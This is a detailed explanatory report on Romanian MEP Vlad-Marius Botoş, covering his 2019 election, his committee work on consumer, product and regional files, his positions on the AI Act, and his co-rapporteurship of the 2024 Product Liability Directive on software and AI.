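# Vlad-Marius Botoş, Romanian Member of the European Parliament, 2019–2024

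## Who is Vlad-Marius Botoş, and how was he elected in 2019?

Vlad-Marius Botoş is a Romanian politician from Arad, a city near the Hungarian border. He was a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) from July 2019 to July 2024 for the Save Romania Union (USR), a liberal, pro-European party that campaigns against corruption. He worked mostly on the internal market, consumer protection and regional policy. He is of interest mainly as one of the two MEPs who drafted Parliament's position on the 2024 Product Liability Directive and led the negotiations. The directive extended liability for harm from defective products to the makers of software, including AI systems.

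### Before Parliament

Botoş was born in Arad in 1986 and studied at the city's Vasile Goldiş Western University. Little has been published about his early career. In the declaration of interests he filed in June 2019, he listed his earlier work as production manager at the company EKR Elektrokontakt Romania, and also a role in Alt Arad, a non-governmental organisation.

Botoş belonged to the Christian Democratic National Peasants' Party from 2006 to 2012. In 2012 he was briefly a member of Civic Force, a small party, and then joined the National Liberal Party (PNL), one of the largest in the country. He left PNL in 2014 and joined USR in 2016, the year it was founded.

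Botoş described one such change of party in The Parliament Magazine's *5 Questions with... Vlad Botoș*, a short questionnaire from the time of the pandemic. He said he left a party that had just won elections for "an almost unknown one" with no popularity and no prospects. He explained that he was a convinced liberal and his old party had begun to take "populist decisions with no connection to liberalism". He called the move the best decision he had ever made.

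He named neither party. USR in 2016 fits his description of the newcomer, since it had only just grown from a Bucharest civic movement into a national party. The party he left is harder to identify. His last party before USR was the PNL, which was on the winning side in the 2012 parliamentary and 2014 presidential elections. But he left it two years before USR existed, so the dates don't fit a direct move from one to the other. His statement is also a politician's account of his own motives, given some years later.

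In the same answers, Botoş called himself direct and a "pragmatic-idealist", and said he had stopped deliberating at length once he realised that even a bad decision was better than none. He credited Winston Churchill with a part in creating the European Union, which he considered a brilliant and extremely practical idea.

### The USR PLUS list

USR chose its candidates for the 2019 European election in an online vote open to all its members. More than 5,000 of them voted, choosing among 80 candidates, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian opposition party members choose candidates for EU Parliament elections* (2018). Cristian Ghinea, a former minister for EU funds, came first, followed by Clotilde Armand, a local councillor in Bucharest, and Nicolae Ştefănuţă, a liaison officer at the European Parliament. The party had won 8.7% of the vote in the 2016 national election, and its president,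 Dan Barna, expected it to do better.

He was already considering a joint list with PLUS, the new party of Dacian Cioloş, a former prime minister and former European Commissioner for agriculture. The two parties agreed on one at the start of February 2019 and called their pact the 2020 Alliance, though it is better known as USR PLUS. The 2020 in the name referred to the Romanian parliamentary election due that year, and the founders hoped a good European result would help them in it, according to Radio Romania International's *Romanian Parties prepare their candidates for the EP election* (2019).

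Cioloş headed the joint list, and the two parties alternated over the first six places. PLUS had the first, third and fifth, and USR had the second, fourth and sixth, which went to Ghinea, Armand and Ştefănuţă in the order of the primary. Botoş, the fourth USR candidate, was seventh. Dragoş Tudorache of PLUS, who later co-led Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI systems, was fifth.

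Romania elects its MEPs from closed lists in a single nationwide constituency. Voters choose a party's list but cannot favour a candidate on it. Parties with less than 5% of the vote get no seats, and the others fill their seats in list order. The alliance therefore needed to win seven of Romania's 32 seats for its seventh candidate to be elected.

### The vote of 26 May 2019

The alliance won eight seats with 22.36% of the vote. The PNL came first, and the governing Social Democratic Party (PSD) finished barely ahead of the alliance.

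Romania allocates its seats by the D'Hondt method. Officials divide each list's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, rank all the results together, and give each list one seat for every result it has among the 32 largest. For the final count, the second-to-last column below shows the result with which each list won its last seat, and the last column shows the result with which it would have competed for one more.

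| List | Votes | Share | Seats | Votes ÷ seats won | Votes ÷ (seats won + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNL | 2,449,068 | 27.00% | 10 | 244,907 | 222,643 |
| PSD | 2,040,765 | 22.50% | 8 | 255,096 | 226,752 |
| USR PLUS | 2,028,236 | 22.36% | 8 | 253,530 | 225,360 |
| PRO Romania | 583,916 | 6.44% | 2 | 291,958 | 194,639 |
| People's Movement Party | 522,104 | 5.76% | 2 | 261,052 | 174,035 |
| Democratic Union of Hungarians | 476,777 | 5.26% | 2 | 238,389 | 158,926 |

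Botoş won the alliance's seventh seat. The alliance's vote divided by seven was about 289,700, while the last of the 32 seats was won with 238,389. If the other lists' votes had stayed the same, the alliance would have had to lose about 470,000 votes, nearly a quarter of its total, for him to miss out.

Support for the alliance was much stronger among Romanians abroad. In a near-complete count published by Energynomics, a Romanian energy news site, USR PLUS had 21.42% inside the country, behind the PNL and the PSD. In the diaspora it came first with 43.88%, while the PSD had 2.41%. But only about 377,000 people voted abroad, compared with 8.7 million at home. The alliance received roughly 165,000 votes from abroad, so Botoş would have won his seat on the domestic vote alone.

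The campaign had centred on the government's conduct. Observers widely read the result as a vote against corruption, according to Ulrike Christl's article *The Romanians voted against corruption*, written for Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The PSD's liberal coalition partner, ALDE, fell below the 5% threshold, and the country's highest court sent the PSD's leader, Liviu Dragnea, to prison for three and a half years. Concern about corruption helps explain how a party that had won 8.7% in 2016 came within 13,000 votes of the PSD with a new ally. It also means that few voters can have chosen the list because of its seventh candidate.

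### Joining Renew Europe

MEPs sit in cross-national political groups, which allocate committee places, speaking time and responsibility for draft laws. All eight USR PLUS members joined Renew Europe, the liberal and centrist group formed after the election around the previous liberal group and French president Emmanuel Macron's party.

The alliance's programme suited that group. In its *Manifestul Alianței 2020 USR PLUS pentru Europa viitorului* (a manifesto for the future of Europe), the alliance presented the election as a contest between those who wanted to strengthen the Union and those who wanted to weaken it, and took the first side. Domestic rivalry was probably another reason to join the group. The PNL already sat with the centre-right European People's Party and the PSD with the Socialists and Democrats, so in either of the two largest groups the newcomers would have been junior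 to a Romanian competitor.

On 19 June 2019, Renew Europe elected Cioloş, the head of Botoş's delegation, as its leader over the Dutch MEP Sophie in 't Veld and the Swedish MEP Fredrick Federley, as Radio România Actualități reported in *Dacian Cioloş elected leader of Renew Europe Group in the EP* (2019). The favourite, Nathalie Loiseau of Macron's party, had withdrawn. Cioloş's election gave the delegation influence in the group from the start of Botoş's first term.

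### When his mandate began

Botoş's mandate began on 2 July 2019, the day the newly elected Parliament first met, according to Parliament's data. The European Parliament's *Marian-Jean MARINESCU*, the official profile of a PNL member who won his seat in the same election, gives the same date. Some short biographies of Botoş wrongly give 10 November 2020 as the date he took office.

Botoş's plenary speeches show that he was already an MEP before November 2020. *169 Plenary speeches of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ*, a dated list on Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work, begins on 16 September 2019. It has 15 entries from before November 2020, including contributions to debates on VAT fraud, a common charger for mobile devices and the regulation of small businesses. The list has a gap from 12 February to 23 November 2020, when the pandemic disrupted Parliament's sittings.

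The November date belongs to another USR politician, Vlad Gheorghe, who was next in line behind the alliance's eight winners. In May 2019 Energynomics reported that Cioloş was likely to give up his seat, which would have made Gheorghe the eighth member, but Cioloş kept it. Romania gained a 33rd seat when the United Kingdom left the EU in early 2020, but it went to the PSD, whose next D'Hondt quotient of 226,752 narrowly beat the alliance's 225,360. Gheorghe finally entered Parliament after Armand resigned to become mayor of Bucharest's Sector 1. His official European Parliament profile, *Vlad GHEORGHE*, dates his membership of Renew Europe from 10 November 2020. The error probably arose because both men are named Vlad, belonged to the same party and were two places apart on the same list.

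### How an MEP shapes a law

An MEP has one vote among some 700 and cannot formally propose an EU law. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can do that. For most laws, Parliament and the Council of national government ministers must then agree on the same text. An individual member's influence comes mostly from committee work.

Each committee covers a field of policy. An MEP is a full member of one or more committees and often a substitute in others, where they can vote when a full member from their group is absent. When the Commission sends a proposal, Parliament assigns it to the committee responsible, and the political groups bargain over which of them will supply the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and steers it through to the final vote. If a proposal falls squarely within the fields of two committees, they can handle it together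 and each appoint a co-rapporteur.

The rapporteur's draft consists of changes to the Commission's text. Other MEPs on the committee can also table amendments, often hundreds of them. Every other political group names a shadow rapporteur. The European Parliament defines this role as following progress on the file and negotiating compromise texts with the rapporteur. These compromises replace competing amendments with a single wording that a majority can support. These negotiations settle much of a law's substance, and a shadow rapporteur from a middle-sized group can have considerable influence if the rapporteur needs that group's votes.

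Committees with a smaller stake in a proposal may send the lead committee an opinion on the parts in their own field. Each opinion has its own rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs, but the lead committee can reject its suggestions.

Once the committee has voted and the full Parliament has not overturned the committee's position, the rapporteur negotiates with the Council in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission takes part, and the shadow rapporteurs attend. The rapporteur represents the whole Parliament and has to reach a deal that most of its groups will accept. Any agreement is provisional until both Parliament and the Council approve it.

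## What did he work on in Parliament, and how did his term end?

Botoş spent most of his five years on two committees. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) deals with the rules for goods and services sold across the EU. He was a full member from July 2019 to November 2021, a substitute until April 2023, and a full member again until July 2024. The Committee on Regional Development (REGI) handles the EU's funds for its poorer regions. He was one of its vice-chairs from February 2021 to the end of the term.

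He also worked on the culture and education committee (CULT). In 2020 he was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur on a change to the European Capitals of Culture calendar, which the pandemic had disrupted. The change moved the turn of Timişoara, a city about 50 kilometres from Arad, from 2021 to 2023. He also belonged to the delegation for relations with Albania and spoke in plenary debates on that country in 2022 and 2023.

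### Consumer and product files

He did most of his committee work as a shadow rapporteur. Parltrack's *8 Shadow reports of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ* covers the reports he followed for his group, and its *10 Shadow opinions of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ* covers opinions on subjects ranging from the EU's climate law to its industrial strategy.

Several of the IMCO files were own-initiative reports, which Parliament adopts without a Commission proposal to set out what it would like to see. A shadow rapporteur on such a report negotiates a political statement with no legal force, though the Commission often draws on these reports when it prepares a law.

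The first of them in IMCO, in November 2020, concerned product safety in the single market. The rapporteur was Marion Walsmann, a German Christian Democrat. MEPs wanted the Commission to update the safety rules for connected products and AI, and to make online marketplaces do more about dangerous goods. Parltrack's *Activities of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2019/2190(INI)* lists 35 amendments by Botoş. One would have added a reference to the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, which set up a system for certifying the security of digital products. Such a reference changes nothing by itself, but it presents protection against hackers as part of a product's safety.

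The Commission proposed a General Product Safety Regulation the following year. Botoş was not the shadow rapporteur this time, but he spoke in the March 2023 debate and signed 13 amendments, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2021/0170(COD)*. In one, he asked that consumers and inspectors have easy access to the contact details of every company in the supply chain. Consumers would also have been able to choose to get product information on paper or digitally, for example through a QR code.

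He was a substitute member of IMCO and the shadow rapporteur for its report on the Toy Safety Directive when the committee finished it in December 2021. The report assessed how the 2009 directive was working in practice. Parliament used it to ask for stricter limits on harmful chemicals and for attention to toys that connect to the internet. The Commission proposed a new toy safety law in 2023.

Another file, completed in committee in December 2023, dealt with virtual worlds, the immersive online environments often called metaverses. The rapporteur, the Spanish conservative Pablo Arias Echeverría, wanted the EU to take a leading part in the technology while protecting users. He began his draft by saying that digitalisation offered many opportunities in medicine, security, education and law enforcement, and had "enormous potential to solve" global problems of poverty and inequality.

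Botoş proposed the more modest wording that digitalisation "could contribute to solving" those problems, as recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2022/2198(INI)*. He also replaced security and law enforcement with the economy in the list of examples, and added that digitalisation could lead to less bureaucracy. This was one of 21 amendments and concerned only an introductory recital, but in it a liberal MEP toned down a conservative colleague's enthusiasm for technology, when one might have expected the reverse.

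Botoş also addressed bureaucracy in the IMCO opinion on intellectual property, which he drafted. The opinion responded to a Commission action plan on patents, trademarks and similar rights, and IMCO sent it to the legal affairs committee in June 2021. In an amendment to his own draft, recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2021/2007(INI)*, he noted that industries relying heavily on intellectual property produced 45% of the EU's GDP, but only 9% of its small and medium-sized firms had registered any such rights. He blamed a lack of information and suggested that high costs and administrative burden might also deter small firms.

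His amendments to the 2022 ecodesign proposal were mostly about the same kind of burden. The proposal allowed the EU to set environmental requirements for almost any product and to require a digital "passport" with information about it. Parltrack's *14 Amendments of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2022/0095(COD)* asks the Commission to avoid "double regulation or overregulation" when it sets requirements. Botoş also wanted to protect business secrets by making other companies in the supply chain specifically request any information a manufacturer could not publish, and receive it securely.

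The Commission had planned a central registry holding information from the passports. His amendment would have limited the registry to a list of product identifiers and the codes or tags that lead to the passports. Most of the data would have stayed with the companies, and the authorities would have had less information in one place.

Botoş was also a shadow rapporteur on a binding law that directly concerned Romania. Some Romanian nurses had difficulty getting their diplomas recognised elsewhere because the courses they took before Romania joined the EU fell short of the EU's minimum requirements. The law, passed in 2024, gave automatic recognition to those who had completed a special upgrading course.

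### Regional development

In REGI, he returned several times to the European cross-border mechanism. Neighbouring countries often have conflicting rules, which can hold up a shared tram line or hospital. In 2018 the Commission proposed letting a border region apply the neighbouring country's rules to a joint project. Parliament supported the idea, but national governments in the Council stopped working on it.

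Parltrack lists contributions by Botoş to three debates on the proposed mechanism. The first, in October 2021, was on the Council's "lack of will" to move forward. In September 2023 Parliament debated changes that might revive the proposal, and in February 2024 it called on the Council to open negotiations. The subject suited an MEP from Arad, since his home region borders Hungary. He did not lead these files, so his contributions are evidence of interest more than of influence. The EU adopted a milder version of the mechanism in 2025, after he had left Parliament.

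He also spoke in October 2022 on FAST-CARE, a law that let governments redirect EU regional funds to help people who had fled the war in Ukraine.

### AI for consumers, 2021

Botoş made his most detailed proposals on AI, other than those on liability, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In early 2021 Parliament was preparing an own-initiative resolution on the digital single market and the use of AI for consumers, with the Irish MEP Deirdre Clune as rapporteur. Parltrack's *Activities of Vlad-Marius BOTOŞ related to 2020/2216(INI)* lists 18 amendments from January and February that year, ten in the internal market committee (IMCO) and eight in the culture committee (CULT). At that point MEPs were still trying to influence the Commission's proposal, which it presented on 21 April.

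Four of the IMCO amendments would have changed the substance of the draft considerably:

| Subject | Clune's draft | Botoş's version |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A broad one, covering all automated decision-making, complex algorithmic systems and machine learning | No concrete definition, so that rules could adapt to new developments |
| Regulatory sandboxes | For start-ups and small companies, whatever the risk of their product | For the same companies, but taking into account the product's risk and possible benefit to welfare |
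| High-risk projects | Specialised review boards to assess benefits and harms | Close cooperation between authorities, and mutual recognition of their decisions |
| Research | One EU centre of excellence for AI | A network of centres |

Botoş was more cautious than the draft on regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which companies try out a new product under a regulator's supervision. He wanted the product's risk to be taken into account. On review boards he was less cautious, and replaced a new layer of scrutiny with a demand that national authorities accept one another's decisions, to keep the single market from fragmenting.

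He argued against defining AI on the grounds that the technology moves fast and that there was no common definition of cybersecurity "or even the internet" either. That is reasonable for a resolution that only sets out political wishes, but harder to apply to a law that regulates AI systems, because companies need to know whether their product is one. The AI Act as adopted contains a definition.

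In another IMCO amendment, he asked the Commission to update product liability and safety rules for AI and other new technologies. The Commission proposed updated liability rules in 2022, and he later served as co-rapporteur on that proposal.

The amendments in the culture committee dealt more with society. Botoş wrote that automated filters for illegal content could produce false positives and suppress legitimate criticism or caricature, and he wanted an effective way to appeal their decisions. He also wanted more people to pursue careers in computing, and named "AI safety" among the new fields that needed professionals. Citing the Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, he argued that the EU was strong in academic research but behind in funding AI and putting it to commercial use. He thought public distrust and poor understanding of AI were partly responsible because they reduced demand,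 and he called on governments to spend money on raising awareness.

Parliament debated the resolution on 19 May 2021. According to the verbatim record of the European Parliament (2021), Botoş spoke in the chamber, in German. Most of his speech was about digitalisation in general. He said it made life easier and let people communicate across distances, as everyone had noticed during the pandemic year. It also offered new tools for analysis and for building development scenarios that could be put into practice. Because the benefits were so large, he said, the rules had to be clear and had to be those of a genuine European single market. He added that both digitalisation and AI should centre on people and respect human rights and freedoms and consumer protection.

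He did not mention the AI Act proposal, then four weeks old, or any particular use of AI. Svenja Hahn, the German MEP who spoke for Renew Europe, called biometric surveillance in public spaces a danger to civil rights and proposed an AI alliance with the United States. The next day Parliament adopted the resolution by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Shaping the digital future of Europe* (2021).

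### The AI Act

On the AI Act, Botoş was Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur for the culture committee's opinion, which covered AI in that committee's fields, such as education and the media. IMCO and the civil liberties committee jointly led Parliament's work on the Act, with the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and Botoş's Romanian colleague Dragoş Tudorache as co-rapporteurs.

Parltrack lists 299 amendments to the Act under Botoş's name, but he may not have written all of them. Members of a political group often sign one another's texts, and the site credits an amendment to everyone who signed it.

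For example, Parltrack's lists for two of his group colleagues overlap. *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *193 Amendments of Sandro GOZI related to 2021/0106(COD)* both include amendment 311, dated 13 June 2022, which would have added a mention of the European Central Bank's opinion to the Act's preamble. Both also include amendment 348, on a recital about the Act's purpose. Adding the two totals would count these amendments twice.

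Many of Botoş's 299 amendments probably have the same explanation. He was not negotiating the Act for his group in the lead committees, so he is unlikely to have drafted so much of the group's position alone. A signature shows support for a text, or at least willingness to back the group's line, but the 18 amendments of 2021 and his speeches are a better guide to his own priorities.

He spoke again on 13 June 2023, in Romanian, in the debate before Parliament voted on its position on the Act (European Parliament, 2023). Botoş described AI as a tool that could benefit many sectors. He said the EU should therefore encourage its development and, as with any tool, make sure that people used it for human well-being.

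He accepted that regulation was necessary where there were major risks to human rights or safety. But he wanted a balance between regulation and development, because the EU was already behind other countries in developing AI. He said it could not impose drastic conditions and limits where they were not needed. Finally, he said education would have to adapt in every member state so that all citizens could share in the benefits.

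Botoş expressed both the worry about falling behind and the interest in education in his 2021 amendments. Neither was unusual in the chamber. Beata Mazurek, a Polish conservative, also warned that Europe could lose the innovation race if it held AI back, and Tudorache ended the debate by calling on Europe to rethink education and leave no one behind.

The sharpest disagreement that day was over facial recognition in public places. The centre-right European People's Party wanted exceptions to the proposed ban on its live use, for cases such as missing children and terrorism. Renew Europe was divided. Karen Melchior of Denmark urged colleagues to ban biometric mass surveillance, while Andrus Ansip of Estonia argued in a written statement against a complete ban on live facial recognition. Botoş did not take a side in his speech or say which of the Act's conditions he considered drastic, so it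 is hard to infer his position on the text from his call for balance. He may have left these points out for lack of time, since speeches in such debates last only a minute or so.

The next day Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and negotiations with the Council began that evening, as Agence Europe reported.

### The totals for his term

Parltrack lists 2,503 amendments, 169 plenary contributions, one report and four opinions for Botoş over the whole term. Nearly an eighth of the amendments were to the AI Act, and the caution about joint signatures applies to the rest as well. The report, on product liability, and the opinions are better evidence of his own work.

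Of the 169 entries in Parltrack's dated list of his plenary contributions, 39 are one-minute speeches, in which MEPs can raise any matter they consider important. Another 17 appear to be explanations of vote, which are short statements of why a member voted as they did. Some debates are listed twice.

Judging by their titles, six of his contributions between October and December 2022 concerned the passport-free Schengen area, mostly Romania's attempt to join it. He also addressed Moldova repeatedly. Only two entries, the debates of 2021 and 2023, have AI in the title.

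### The 2024 election

Botoş had entered Parliament through an alliance of two parties, USR and PLUS, which merged in 2021. Dacian Cioloş, who briefly led the merged party, left in 2022 and founded a new one, REPER. Several of the MEPs elected in 2019 went with him, but Botoş stayed with USR.

For the European election of 9 June 2024, USR joined two smaller centre-right parties in the United Right Alliance. The PSD and the PNL, which had been rivals in 2019 but now governed together, ran a joint list and won 19 of Romania's 33 seats. The United Right Alliance won 8.7% of the vote and three seats. REPER ran separately and fell short of the 5% threshold.

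The alliance's three seats went to former USR president Dan Barna, former health minister Vlad Voiculescu, and Eugen Tomac of the People's Movement Party. Because the lists were closed, the seats had to go to the first three names on the alliance's list, and Botoş was not one of them.

His last recorded plenary contribution was on 24 April 2024, in a debate on a competitive and inclusive Europe. His mandate ended on 15 July 2024, the day before the new Parliament first met. The available record does not cover his public or professional work after that date.

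## What was his part in making software and AI subject to product liability?

The Product Liability Directive, on which Botoş was co-rapporteur, replaces a law from 1985. That law required producers to compensate people for harm from defective products even if the producers had not been careless. It was written with physical goods in mind and defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. This left it unclear whether software counted, especially software that customers download or use over the internet.

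The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that, even under no-fault liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The defect and the causal link are often hard to prove. They accounted for 53% of rejected claims, according to Commission figures in the joint committee report on the new directive (European Parliament, 2023). However, about 60% of claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded, according to the same passage.

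The 1985 law was also poorly suited to software. It let a producer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That is reasonable for a kettle, but a software company can introduce a fault years later through an update.

The Commission proposed a new directive in September 2022 that listed software as a product and treated the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Manufacturers would also be liable for updates under their control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Courts would be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, could presume a defect. The proposal also added psychological harm and loss of data to the damage covered, and dropped the old €500 minimum for property damage.

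Parliament gave the proposal jointly to IMCO and the legal affairs committee, which appointed their rapporteurs on 31 January 2023. IMCO chose Botoş, who was still a substitute member, and legal affairs chose Pascal Arimont, a Belgian member of the European People's Party (EPP). Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products* lists Karen Melchior as a shadow rapporteur for Renew Europe, so negotiating for the group was not Botoş's job.

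### The dispute over software

MEPs disagreed most clearly about standalone software, meaning programs sold on their own rather than built into a device. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, wanted the directive's preamble to name "stand alone software and any kind of software", however the customer obtained it. His amendment appears in Parltrack's *Activities of René REPASI related to 2022/0302(COD)*.

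Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), wanted the opposite. Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)* lists his 60 amendments. One would have exempted standalone software and "new innovative software" from liability, so as not to hamper innovation. Another would have ruled out a finding of defect where built-in software had only the kinds of bugs and glitches that the public should expect.

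The Social Democrats argued that it made no sense to compensate victims for damage from a smart fire alarm but not for damage from a faulty computer program. In *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, the S&D Group said it had led the opposition to a "right-wing block" that resisted covering all software. This is the group's account of its own success and does not name the block's members, so it is not evidence of where Botoş stood. In the explanatory statement to the joint report, he and Arimont mentioned embedded software as one reason for the reform but took no position on standalone software.

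The committees sided with the Social Democrats on the main point and left out Jurzyca's exemption for standalone software. Their text covered software "irrespective of the mode of supply", including programs run in the cloud or used as an online service.

But the committees made two exceptions. The first was for free and open-source software, whose code anyone can use and change. It would be exempt unless the supplier charged for it, or asked for personal data and used the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that built free software into a commercial product would be liable for defects in that software, but the volunteer who wrote the code would not.

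The other exception was for small software makers, those with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. They would not be liable if another company was liable for the same damage. A victim would always have had someone to sue, but that company might have been unable to pay.

### The co-rapporteurs' own position

Rapporteurs write the explanatory statement in their own name, and committees do not vote on it. It is therefore the best evidence of what Botoş and Arimont themselves wanted, although it does not distinguish Botoş's views from Arimont's. On two important points, it conflicts with the text the committees adopted.

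The co-rapporteurs wrote that EU data protection laws already dealt adequately with lost or corrupted data, and that they saw no need to include this type of harm. Jurzyca had also proposed deleting it. The committees kept it only for irreversible loss of non-professional data where the financial damage exceeded €1,000. They set the threshold to avoid large numbers of small lawsuits.

The other was the burden of proof, which Social Democrats and Greens wanted to reverse so that the company would have to prove its product was not defective. The Commission had not proposed this and defended its choice to MEPs in March 2023, as reported in Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023). It preferred a limited presumption for technically or scientifically complex cases. The claimant would have to show that the product contributed to the damage, and that the product was likely defective or a defect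 likely caused the damage.

Botoş and Arimont opposed a general reversal of the burden of proof. They wanted courts to ease the burden case by case, where it was plausible that a defect was "highly likely" both to exist and to have caused the damage. Their test was stricter than the Commission's and close to Jurzyca's, which required a defect to be "very likely".

By contrast, the committees' text would have required a claimant facing excessive difficulties to establish only that the product might have contributed to the damage, and that it might have been defective or its defect might have been a cause. Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Social Democrat, gave the example of complex software that malfunctions while helping a driver to park. The driver would need to show only that a defect was possible and that it caused an accident. Since a defect is possible in almost any complex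 program, this came fairly close to the reversal that the co-rapporteurs opposed.

The co-rapporteurs' statement probably dates from an earlier stage of the negotiations, because it fits the final report poorly. Botoş accepted a compromise more favourable to claimants than his own stated position. After the vote, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position*, he said that he and his colleagues had integrated "all the key elements that are dear to the various political groups".

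The committees adopted the report on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2. Jurzyca and Miroslav Radačovský, an unaffiliated Slovak member, voted against. In a minority statement, Jurzyca and his Polish ECR colleague Kosma Złotowski objected that the Commission had not shown the reform's overall effect on consumers. They thought the reform's rules on proof and unclear definitions of damage could raise costs for businesses and consumers.

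The report also lists 28 organisations that had given input on the draft. Most were companies or trade associations, among them Google, Meta, Amazon and several insurers. The list also included BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and the Arad office of Romania's consumer protection authority. Arad is Botoş's home city, so he, rather than Arimont, probably consulted that office.

### What he said about the directive

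Botoş gave a short statement to Parliament's press service at each of the three main stages. In October 2023 he described a balance between "the interests of citizens and legal clarity for economic operators" on software and data loss, as quoted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*. He now praised the treatment of data loss, although he and Arimont had originally not wanted to include it. He also welcomed that consumer protection agencies would help people build a case.

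When negotiators reached a deal with the Council in December, he said all Europeans should have the same right to compensation. He added that "it has to be done carefully, to ensure a balance and encourage innovation", according to the European Parliament's *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*. After the final vote in March 2024, he said the aim had been "to relieve the burden on victims of defective products" and to give businesses clarity (IEU Monitoring, 2024).

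In these statements, Botoş spoke generally of innovative products and new technologies and never mentioned AI by name. Arimont did in March, when he said the directive ensured that defective "software, apps and AI lead to liability".

### The deal with the Council

Parliament confirmed the committees' position on 16 October 2023, and its negotiators reached an agreement with the Council on 14 December. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability for defective products* (2024) contains the final text. It compares with the earlier versions as follows:

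| Subject | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Final directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Covered, on a device or in the cloud | Covered, including online services | Covered, including online services |
| Free and open-source software | Exempt outside commercial activity | Exempt unless supplied for a price or for certain uses of personal data | Exempt outside commercial activity |
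| Small software makers | No special rule | Not liable if another company is | Liable to the victim, but a business customer can agree not to reclaim the money from them |
| Data loss | Covered unless the data are used only for work | Irreversible loss of non-work data, above €1,000 | Loss of data not used for work, with no minimum |
| Proof in complex cases | Product contributed to the damage; defect or causal link likely | Contribution possible; defect or causal link possible | Defect or causal link likely |
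| Time limit for slow-emerging injuries | 15 years | 30 years | 25 years |

The negotiators restored the Commission's word "likely" in the rules on proof, but dropped the Commission's separate requirement to show that the product had contributed to the damage. The result is harder for claimants than Parliament's version but easier than the version in the co-rapporteurs' statement. Andreas Schwab, who negotiated for the EPP in IMCO, defended the outcome in the EPP Group's *Protect consumers from flawed and broken products*, saying the burden on companies had to stay within reasonable limits because they were already liable without fault.

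Small software companies did not get the exemption that Parliament had wanted, so victims can sue them as they would any other manufacturer. If a larger company builds a small company's program into its product and pays the compensation, it can normally try to recover the money from the small company, unless their contract rules this out.

The Commission proposed a limit of 15 years for slow-emerging injuries, according to its text as printed in the joint report. Parliament wanted 30 years and the Council 20, and the final limit is 25. PubAffairs Bruxelles and Agence Europe both wrongly reported that MEPs had raised the limit from 20 years to 30. The normal limit is ten years in all versions.

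One provision that Botoş had singled out became weaker. Parliament's version required member states to ensure that consumer authorities gave people guidance on their claims. In the final directive, such help appears only in the preamble, where it is described as important but no separate duty is created.

### Disclosure and technical complexity

Companies had reason to worry about the rules on evidence, because a court could order them to reveal confidential material and it was unclear when a case would be complex enough for a presumption. To address these concerns, Jurzyca proposed that no defendant should have to disclose source code, and that a presumption should require "demonstrably" complex technology, very serious damage and a particularly vulnerable claimant.

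The negotiators rejected blanket protection for source code but put limits on disclosure. Claimants must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. They can then obtain only evidence that is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to documents or hearings. Companies can also request evidence from claimants.

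The directive sets no threshold for when complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, and judges decide case by case. The preamble lists machine learning as one factor in complexity. Under the preamble, claimants need not explain how an AI system works or why its characteristics make their case hard to prove, but a company can dispute that the difficulty is excessive. National courts may reach different answers until higher courts settle the question.

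The two committees approved the deal by 40 votes to 2 in February 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs give green light to European Parliament/EU Council agreement* (2024). On 12 March, the full Parliament adopted it by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions. The Council adopted it in October, three months after Botoş left Parliament.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump in March 2027. An AI program from a small software firm calculates the doses. In June 2029 the company sends out a faulty update. The pump gives one patient too much insulin, and she spends two weeks in hospital.

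The patient can claim against the pump manufacturer, and against the software firm if its program was the defective component. Each can be liable for the full amount, so she does not have to divide the blame between them. If the pump manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, she can claim against a company that handled the pump's storage and dispatch.

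Because the manufacturer controlled the update, it remains liable for a defect that the update introduced, even if the pump worked properly in 2027. It could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That would be difficult if ordinary testing would have revealed the defect.

The patient must prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. Her hospital records and the pump's dose history might make her claim plausible enough to obtain the company's test results for the update. After that, much depends on what happened:

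- If the company fails to disclose the relevant evidence, the court must presume that the pump was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect if the pump obviously malfunctioned, for example by emptying its whole reservoir at once, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- If she has established the defect and her injury is typical of it, as dangerously low blood sugar is of an insulin overdose, the court must presume the causal link.
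- If the doses were only slightly too high and the reason lies deep inside the AI program, she may face excessive difficulties even with the company's documents. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely.

The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with evidence that she entered the wrong body weight. A court could also reduce her compensation if she carelessly failed to install a fix.

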